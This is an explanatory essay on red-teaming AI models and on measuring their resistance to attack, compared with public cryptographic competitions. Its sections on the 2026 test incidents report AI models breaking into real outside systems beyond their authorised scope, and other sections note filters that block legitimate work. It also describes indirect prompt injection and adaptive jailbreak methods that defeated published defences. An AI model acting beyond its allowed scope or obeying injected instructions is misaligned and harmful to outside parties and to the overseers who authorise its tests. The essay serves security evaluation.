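Hired experts can work with material that a developer would not show the public. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs private contests for vetted participants who have signed confidentiality agreements. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some of these contests use models without safeguards. Experts can also spend days developing a single attack, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Fable 5. But there are few such experts, and a developer can only hire those it already knows about. The most successful attacker in Gray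 Swan's original public contest was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom few companies would have thought to hire.

That contest took place on the Arena, a website that Gray Swan opened in September 2024. Contestants usually jailbroke even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The company relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The targets are now agents, models that browse the web and take other actions for a user. Contestants attack them by hiding instructions in a web page or other material that the agent will read, a method called indirect prompt injection. If the attack succeeds, the agent follows the hidden instructions instead of the user's.

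Contests attract ideas that a developer would not think to pay for, but contestants can drift towards easy targets, as the crowdworkers in Feffer and colleagues' comparison did, so a target may survive only because contestants lost interest in it. The public Arena offers only models with safeguards, so its results don't show what a model could do without them. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical skill than attacks on chatbots, and that fewer people are now able and willing to attempt them. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them interested.

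Automated search replaces the human attacker with a program. The program generates an attack, scores the target's response, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. A developer can run the same search on every new version of a model. The weak point is the score, because the program may raise it without achieving the attacker's goal. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) saw this in *The Attacker Moves Second* when they trained a language model to make another model produce a certain phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but revealed almost nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

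The researchers also compared the search with human contestants on 29 tasks in which the attacker had to hijack an agent. On each task, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of the tasks. This comparison favoured the people, because hundreds of them could try each task and the search ran only once. Only three contestants attempted all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two, so it was about as good as a strong individual. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks, which suggests that it is better at adapting known tricks than at inventing new ones.

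### Why the attacker must adapt

In Shannon's game, the designer chooses a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. A static test fixes the attacks first, so the designer can block every attack on the list and still leave the system vulnerable to a slight variation on one of them.

Researchers learned this in the 2010s from image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Many people proposed defences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that adversarial examples could get past ten methods designed to detect them. The attacker only had to find a picture that fooled both the detector and the classifier.

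Training an image classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures did not protect it from attacks. Nasr and colleagues recount that training gave meaningful protection only when a program kept creating new attacks while the classifier learned. Even then, the training protected only against the kinds of attack the program could create.

Attacks on image classifiers needed little compute because a program can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel will affect the classifier's answer, then change all the pixels in the most damaging direction. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another word. Automated attacks on language models were therefore slow and unreliable, and researchers who tested defences often reused lists of old jailbreaks or ran a standard search with little compute. Nasr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing was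 in a worse state for language models than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had first reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack works, of nearly zero. The researchers chose attacks to suit each defence from four families:

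- *Gradient-based attacks* adapt the pixel method to text. They use the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording will bring the forbidden answer closer. The researchers found them unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to attack. The model makes five attempts in a session, sees the target's reply and a score after each, and learns from the results of many sessions.
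- *Search* keeps a collection of earlier attempts. One language model rewrites the promising ones, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The search could query its target up to 800 times for each task.
- *Human red-teaming* took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | How it works | Results of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
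| Prompting | Extra instructions tell the model what to trust or refuse | Over 95% success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and up to 98% against RPO |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers, 96% against MetaSecAlign, and success in every case tested against StruQ |
| Filtering | A separate detector looks for attacks | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard |
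| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test for signs of tampering | 95% against MELON, and success in every case against Data Sentinel |

The static tests were most misleading for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time against both defences. Some successful attacks presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so reminding the agent of the user's request did not help.

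These figures depend on the model behind the defence. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting 28% of the time. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks never succeeded, but the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. The researchers believe a larger budget would have raised these rates too, but did not test this. The GPT-5 Mini result still supports their main argument, because a developer who relied on the fixed attacks would have reported a perfect defence.

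Attacks on MELON directly test Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to hidden instructions. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about this check, and 95% of the time when it was given that information. Keeping the method secret would therefore have stopped only about one in five of the attacks that succeeded with it.

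The human contestants did not know which defences, if any, they faced, yet they defeated every challenge. Most attempts failed, and only 0.4% of submissions worked when MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a low success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying, though it would deter one who could expect to be caught after a few failures.

The study has two important limits. The researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They also left out systems in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text. Hidden instructions cannot change an existing plan, so the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Such systems suit only tasks that the agent can plan in advance, but they show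 that not every design fails as these 12 defences did.

The filters also interfered with legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the benchmark's legitimate tasks without a defence, but only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard looked comparatively strong, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time, but the researchers doubted it would stay that way if its owners adjusted it to interfere less.

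### What later tests added

An attacker who gets several attempts may succeed by learning from the replies or just by trying often enough. To separate the two, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) gave a small attacking model ten attempts at each harmful request. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two targets, the success rate against the strongest defence rose from 9.7% in the static test to 45%. Most of this increase remained when the attacker could not see the replies and was told only that it had failed.

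At least for small models such as these, much of the danger that static tests miss seems to come from attackers trying repeatedly. This makes the widespread use of static tests harder to excuse, because a developer could learn a good deal by allowing more attempts. The static test also ranked two defences in the wrong order on one model, so a developer who relied on it would have picked the weaker one.

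Agents that use websites are vulnerable too. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pages with harmless-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to places the attacker chose. They gave their attacking program information about how each defence worked and let it revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. It succeeded about 92% of the time on average, counting only cases where the agent completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake sign-in page.

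Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets, such as a database access code, in a model's instructions and set another model to extract them. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, and one defence held against the persistent attacker. A written rule against revealing credentials failed in round 49, with ten attacks per round. Security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions lasted until round 277. The failures were sudden, with a single reply giving away the secrets after long periods of almost no leakage. A shorter test would have made the rules at the start and end look sound.

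The defence that held was ordinary software outside the model, which compared each reply with the model's secret instructions and blocked any that contained text from them. The researchers reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They argue that persuasion can get a model to do almost anything but has no effect on a fixed comparison of two texts.

That argument is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the number makes it look. The filter blocked replies that contained copied text, and the scoring program counted a leak only if it found copied text. A reply that spelled a password backwards would probably have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. The same scores guided the attacking model's next attempts, so they didn't steer it toward such replies. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and their paper recommends its tools.

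Their results also show that defences inside the model have some value. When the researchers used every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was too low for any reply to have contained a secret. The filter also has a narrower use, because a developer has to know exactly which text must not get out. A developer can easily specify a password but can't list every sentence that might help someone build a weapon, so safeguards against dangerous advice still depend on a model's judgement.

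### When the attacker leaves the test

Red teams now use AI models as attackers as well as targets, and in 2026 some of these models attacked systems outside the test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

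*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains Anthropic's four cases. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The testers had therefore authorised attacks on imaginary companies while giving the models a route to real ones. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the models' behaviour. It found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

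The financial tests also run on live systems, but the testers know this, and a control team manages the risks. A human tester who reached a stranger's computer would normally recognise that it was out of scope and stop. The incidents show that testers cannot yet rely on a model to do the same, especially after telling it that nothing around it is real. Testers need to confirm that the test environment is closed before they put an attacker inside it.

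Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan attacks its own simulated environments, and brings in outsiders to do the same, to find out whether an agent could escape. The company also monitors running agents for signs that one has escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. The Arena's rules require a person to be in charge of each agent, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

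The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed similar escapes, how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the Act leaves developers free to set their own rules of engagement for tests that can damage other people's computers.

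## Measuring how hard a system is to break

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so recording only whether a system was broken can't distinguish the strongest from the weakest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one system that took an expert ten minutes to break and another that took more than seven hours. Cryptographers have a similar problem, since an attacker with unlimited time can try every key of an ordinary cipher. They therefore estimate the amount of work needed to break a cipher, which Shannon called W. Testers of AI models have three rougher measures: attack success rate, expert time and cost to break.

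### Success rates and repeated attempts

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who asks two models to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately. The other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

A rate per attempt can mislead in the opposite direction, because a low number looks safe. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then

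1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 500 has a 99% chance. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks even though a persistent attacker is almost certain to get through.

In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026. If attempts were independent, ten would have a 3% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and a 70% chance of breaking Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra would rise to 95%.

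But the attempts were not independent. The 4,508 contestants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. By the formula, almost anyone who sent 1,200 messages would have succeeded, yet only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, broke anything. Some probably gave up early, but the successes must also have been concentrated among skilled contestants.

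Success rates vary by request as well as by attacker. Suppose a filter always blocks half of the harmful requests in a test, and each attempt at the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 500 attempts the attacker has answers to about half of the requests, instead of the 99% that the formula gives. The formula also overestimates success if the attempts are near-copies of each other, because whatever stopped the first will probably stop the rest, and it underestimates success if the attacker learns from each refusal. Testers therefore need to measure success after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, because they cannot reliably calculate it from the success rate of a single attempt.

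Success rates also depend on which attacks the testers chose. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, says organisations often use informal collections of attacks, which makes their results hard to reproduce or compare. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the choice of attack can change which of two models appears harder to break. They compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. When a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, the training reduced the success rate from 98% to 75%. When the attack used the model's internals to search for a suffix to add to the prompt, the success rate rose from 36% to 67% after the training.

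The same researchers proposed measuring how much computation an attacker uses. With ready-made jailbreak templates and ten attempts, they broke three sizes of another model, Qwen2.5, at almost equal rates of between 94% and 99%. But reaching a 50% success rate took nearly three times as much computation on the largest as on the smallest. Some of this increase doesn't reflect greater resistance, because a larger model uses more computation for every reply, including refusals.

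### Expert time

AISI compared how long it took an expert to find a universal jailbreak that would produce answers about biological misuse in each of two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For the first system, the expert found and applied a publicly known method in ten minutes. For the second, the expert had to develop a new method, which took seven hours. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, but the second took about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

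The improvement did not extend to every kind of harm. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Developers had concentrated their defences on biology, where it may also be easier to block dangerous requests without blocking many legitimate ones. A customer who reads only the biology result could badly overestimate the model's other safeguards.

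How hard a model is to break seems to depend more on the developer's investment than on the model's general ability. Using results from a public contest, AISI found that scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Models with published weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, are especially easy to break because an attacker can remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters.

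Davies called expert time "a pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold figure is fragile because it comes from one attack on each of two systems. The ten minutes also depended on what the expert already knew, since someone else had invented the attack. AISI's testers presumably became more skilled in the six months between the systems, in which case the comparison understates the improvement.

AISI's results from 2026 are mostly about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which describes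 OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported.

Six hours is still less than a working day, but it is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harms outside biology, which suggests that developers have begun to defend against cyber misuse more seriously.

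### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard expresses in dollars how hard a model is to break. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. They tried all 1,500 on four models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

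They tested every combination on eight harmful requests in each domain and kept those that worked on at least four. They tried these on 24 new requests, and those that worked on half went on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for one domain. Anthropic's definition of "universal" in the Fable 5 dispute had no such threshold.

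| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

The $58 is an average. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on the random attacks against Grok by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A criminal needs only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimated the cost of searching until the first success. They multiplied three quantities:

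- the price of one message to the model
- the number of messages needed to test each combination
- the number of combinations an attacker would try before finding one that works.

In this estimate, the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining combination on about 100 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The researchers raised the estimated price if the successful combinations were near-duplicates, because ten variants of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances of success than ten unrelated ideas do.

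The estimated cost of breaking a model varies considerably with the method used to calculate it. For Grok in the cyber domain, the simple average was $24, searching for a first success cost $206, and an attacker who skipped the eight-request screen would spend $954. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

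FAR.AI calculated the figure for the two strongest models differently because it found no jailbreaks and could not divide by zero. If 1,000 independent combinations all fail, the formula for repeated attempts gives 95% confidence that no more than about three in 1,000 would succeed. FAR.AI converted a limit of this kind into a minimum search cost of $14,200. It gave the same minimum for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, so the figure reflects how much FAR.AI searched and cannot be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

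Grok and Gemini also have that minimum in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore wrong to say that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The leaderboard's prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they include the model's usage fees but not wages. FAR.AI judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Its automated graders missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, so the true counts may be higher.

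The most important limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance. As in Shannon's game, the lowest cost among known attacks can only overestimate the true minimum. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because they cost too much to run on this scale, and its fixed attacks found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the model that AISI broke in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000. AISI works with developers and may have had advantages that a criminal lacks, but the comparison shows that the cheapest attack can cost far less than an estimate from one particular search. Gleave and his co-authors also report a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

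### Prizes as prices

A developer can also offer a prize for breaking the system and see whether anyone claims it. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a market in which testers compete to sell reports of software defects. The price at which someone will sell the next report indicates how hard the next defect is to find. If someone claims a prize, the break took no more effort than they thought the prize was worth. If nobody does, the people who knew about the prize may have expected the break to take more effort than that.

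Anthropic reported a test of this kind in early 2025. It had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make a model guarded by its new classifiers answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. That February, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

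The prize and the hours worked give very different estimates of what it costs to break the system. At $100 an hour, 3,000 hours of work would have cost $300,000, twenty times the $15,000 prize. Many participants must have worked for interest or reputation, or given up after a short time. An unclaimed prize is also weaker evidence of security than its size suggests, because entrants have to account for the chance of winning nothing. Someone who expects a one-in-ten chance of winning would rationally put in only $1,500 worth of effort. Confidentiality terms can deter other capable people from entering.

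The size of a bounty indicates how hard a system is to break only for the task in the rules. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a $25,000 prize that OpenAI offered in April 2026 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Entrants had to get answers to five questions with a single prompt, starting from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. The offer covered the model only in OpenAI's Codex desktop application, so an unclaimed prize would be little evidence of how hard the same model is to jailbreak in ChatGPT.

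Contests such as Gray Swan's collect many attempted attacks for little money. The company has paid just over $1 million in prizes for 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents each. Prize spending doesn't measure the cost of breaking a system, though, because most contestants work for nothing.

### When attacks become cheaper

A system can become easier to break even if it doesn't change. Automation has already reduced the effort required, including through a technique AISI introduced in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Publication also reduces the effort, because someone can copy a jailbreak from a website in minutes, as AISI's expert did with the first system, even if discovering it took days. An estimate of this effort is therefore of little use without a date and a list of the attacker's tools, and testers have to repeat the measurement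 when better tools appear.

Attackers can also try to save money by developing an attack on one model and using it on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with suffixes they had optimised on an open model. The suffixes succeeded on only 15% of requests against the second model, but the attacker did not have to pay for a new search.

Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 records automatic searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 chip. AISI still found jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, so an extensive search by the defender doesn't guarantee that the remaining jailbreaks are hard to find.

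Raising the price of breaking a system can be worthwhile even if the increase is temporary. AISI expects dangerous capabilities to become cheap eventually, because the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay that point, giving governments and companies an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. How much time they gain depends on who the attackers are. A price of $14,000 might discourage a lone amateur, but a state or a profitable criminal group could easily pay it.

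### Resistance and usefulness

A developer could win any of these comparisons with a model that refuses everything. Anthropic acknowledged that the version nobody broke in its bounty had refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The version that the public broke within a week refused far fewer. Different people attacked it under different rules, so refusing less may not be why it was broken, but the first version's success is less impressive given how much it refused.

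FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests, since all 360 of its test requests are harmful. Claude Fable 5 did as well as any model on it, yet Anthropic had admitted that Fable 5's filters also blocked harmless programming work. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreaking techniques are used.

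A combined score for helpfulness and resistance to attack penalises a model that refuses everything, but a helpful model that is easy to break can score about the same as a secure one that is tiresome to use. A hospital choosing a model for its staff and a government worried about biological weapons would weigh those faults differently, so they need the two results separately. Both results need to come from the same version of the model with the same settings, because a developer could otherwise report the resistance of a strict configuration and the helpfulness of a lenient one.

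## Public cryptographic competitions

In cryptography, attacks by outsiders are a formal stage in approving a design. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public competitions for new ciphers and related schemes since 1997, and software worldwide uses the winners.

### How a NIST competition works

NIST begins a competition with a public call that sets out what a design must do and how strong it must be. Each team submits a full specification, working code, test data and an estimate of the resources the easiest attack would need. NIST puts the entries online for anyone to attack and posts all relevant comments in full, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*. After a year or more, it drops the weaker entries, gives its reasons in a report and starts another round with the rest. It then drafts a standard from the designs it prefers and asks for comments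 again.

NIST defines strength by comparison with an existing cipher, AES. At the lowest level, breaking a new design must be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possibility, which NIST estimates would take about 2¹⁴³ logic-gate operations. An attack that needs fewer operations refutes a design's claim to meet this level, even if no computer could ever carry it out.

The current competition is for digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today. NIST has already standardised replacements, but in 2022 it called for more, mainly because it wanted some with a different mathematical basis. It received 50 submissions, accepted 40 and kept 14 for a second round (NIST, 2025). In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures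 for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged researchers to attack the designs and to look for errors in the specifications and security proofs. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST named the nine candidates that would advance to a third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

Researchers can break weak designs within days of publication. When China published the candidates in its own competition, NGCC, in September 2026, researchers posted 104 findings in three days and broke five designs on the second day (Ivezic, 2026, *NGCC Round 1*). Other attacks only lower the estimate of a design's security. PQShield's *History*, a log of events in the NIST competition, records one that cut a version of the signature scheme UOV to about 128 bits of security, yet UOV is among the nine. A team can respond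 to such an attack by enlarging its keys, provided the design stays efficient enough to be worth using.

### AES and its security margin

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) has withstood public attack longer than any other competition winner. NIST opened the AES competition in 1997 and accepted 15 designs. Schneier's Twofish reached the final five, but in 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the standard the following year.

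AES scrambles a message 16 bytes at a time. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges and mixes the bytes, and combines the result with material from the key. It runs ten rounds with a 128-bit key and 12 or 14 with longer keys. The best known attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key, so researchers study versions with fewer rounds. The security margin is the number of rounds left over after the most that a substantially faster attack can break. Such attacks reached seven rounds in 2000 and have got no further, which leaves a margin of three.

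In July 2026 Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who had also worked on the attacks against 12 AI defences, used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best seven-round attack, from 2013. The older attack had to guess nine bytes of the key. The model found a calculation whose result does not depend on one of those bytes, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the new attack as 200 to 800 times faster.

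That figure covers only computing time. The attacker must also get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that a version of the attack that balances data against computing time has a complexity of about 2⁹⁶, compared with 2⁹⁹ in 2013, an improvement by a factor of six or seven in 13 years.

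Aumasson writes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may be the more significant result. One model's failure is modest evidence, but it adds to 25 years of human failures, including what the cryptographer Matthew Green calls a substantial amount of private testing by the US National Security Agency (*some notes about anthropics new results*, Cryptography Engineering, 2026).

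### Rainbow and SIKE

Users get warning from a shrinking security margin only when attacks improve gradually. In 2022, researchers broke two candidates in NIST's earlier competition for quantum-resistant schemes much more suddenly.

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and by 2020 it was one of three signature finalists. To forge a Rainbow signature, an attacker has to solve a large set of quadratic equations. The signer can solve them easily because the signer knows their hidden layered structure. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to exploit the layers to recover a secret key at the lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop. Larger keys would have eliminated Rainbow's advantage over UOV, the simpler scheme it extends. Beullens and Ding are now both on the team that submitted UOV.

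SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, got further, and NIST advanced it to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. David Jao and Luca De Feo had published the underlying idea in 2011. On 30 July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's secret is a path between two elliptic curves. To make the exchange work, each user also publishes where the path sends certain points, and Castryck and Decru used those points, with a theorem from 1997, to reconstruct the path. The same attack broke SIKE's largest version within a day, so larger keys could not fix the problem.

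Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken, and the idea behind SIKE was 11. Beullens published his attack on Rainbow little more than four months before NIST announced which schemes it would standardise. Nothing in the procedure guaranteed that he would find the attack before the announcement.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was the only one of the nine third-round signature schemes to use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its signatures were only 555 bytes long, and computers could produce them quickly using whole-number arithmetic. NIST advanced it for those reasons but asked for more study of the mathematical problem its security depends on. The forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* quotes NIST's view that a fuller understanding of "relatively novel security assumptions" would be a primary challenge for HAWK.

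HAWK starts from the simplest grid, in which every coordinate is a whole number, and disguises it. The secret key is a matrix *B* that describes the grid by short vectors. The public key is *Q* = *B*\**B*, where *B*\* is *B* transposed, with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. *Q* gives the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions. Anyone who finds a matrix that produces the same *Q* can forge the owner's signatures.

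In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of the disguised grid could halve the number of security bits. Nobody knew of such a symmetry. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how to find one:

1. The entries of HAWK's matrices are combinations of powers of a number ζ. Let τ be the operation that replaces ζ with −ζ, and let *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*). An attacker cannot calculate *V* directly, because *B* is secret, but *V* satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone.
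2. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as HAWK's own. *V* is one of its shortest vectors, and known algorithms can find it.
3. *V* supplies the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method turns it into a working key.

The search for short vectors takes up nearly all the computation. By a common rule of thumb, one search in β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) steps. HAWK's designers calculated that an attacker on HAWK-512 would need to search in 452 dimensions, which takes about 2¹³² steps. The new attack needs only 257 dimensions, or about 2⁷⁵ steps. The figures below for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are higher because they include individual logic gates and many repeated searches.

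| Version | Cost before the attack | Proven upper limit after it | Heuristic estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁴⁷ |
| HAWK-256 | 2⁷⁴ for one search | 2⁵² for one search | none given |

HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 only as a practice target for attackers. Straznickas and Weis recovered keys for it in a few hours on one server. No computer can break HAWK-512 still, but doing so would now take well under the 2¹⁴³ operations that NIST requires, so its security claim failed.

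Mythos did most of the mathematics. The Anthropic researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model used the published literature and mathematical software. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. This figure is for one successful search and is not an average cost of breaking a design, since someone who picked another candidate could spend as much and find nothing.

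Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they reviewed it before its publication on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reports that another cryptographer confirmed the result on NIST's public forum within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement. They had already had weeks to decide what to do, which helps explain the quick withdrawal. They could have restored the intended strength by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK would then have lost the efficiency that justified it.

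### Whether the process had worked

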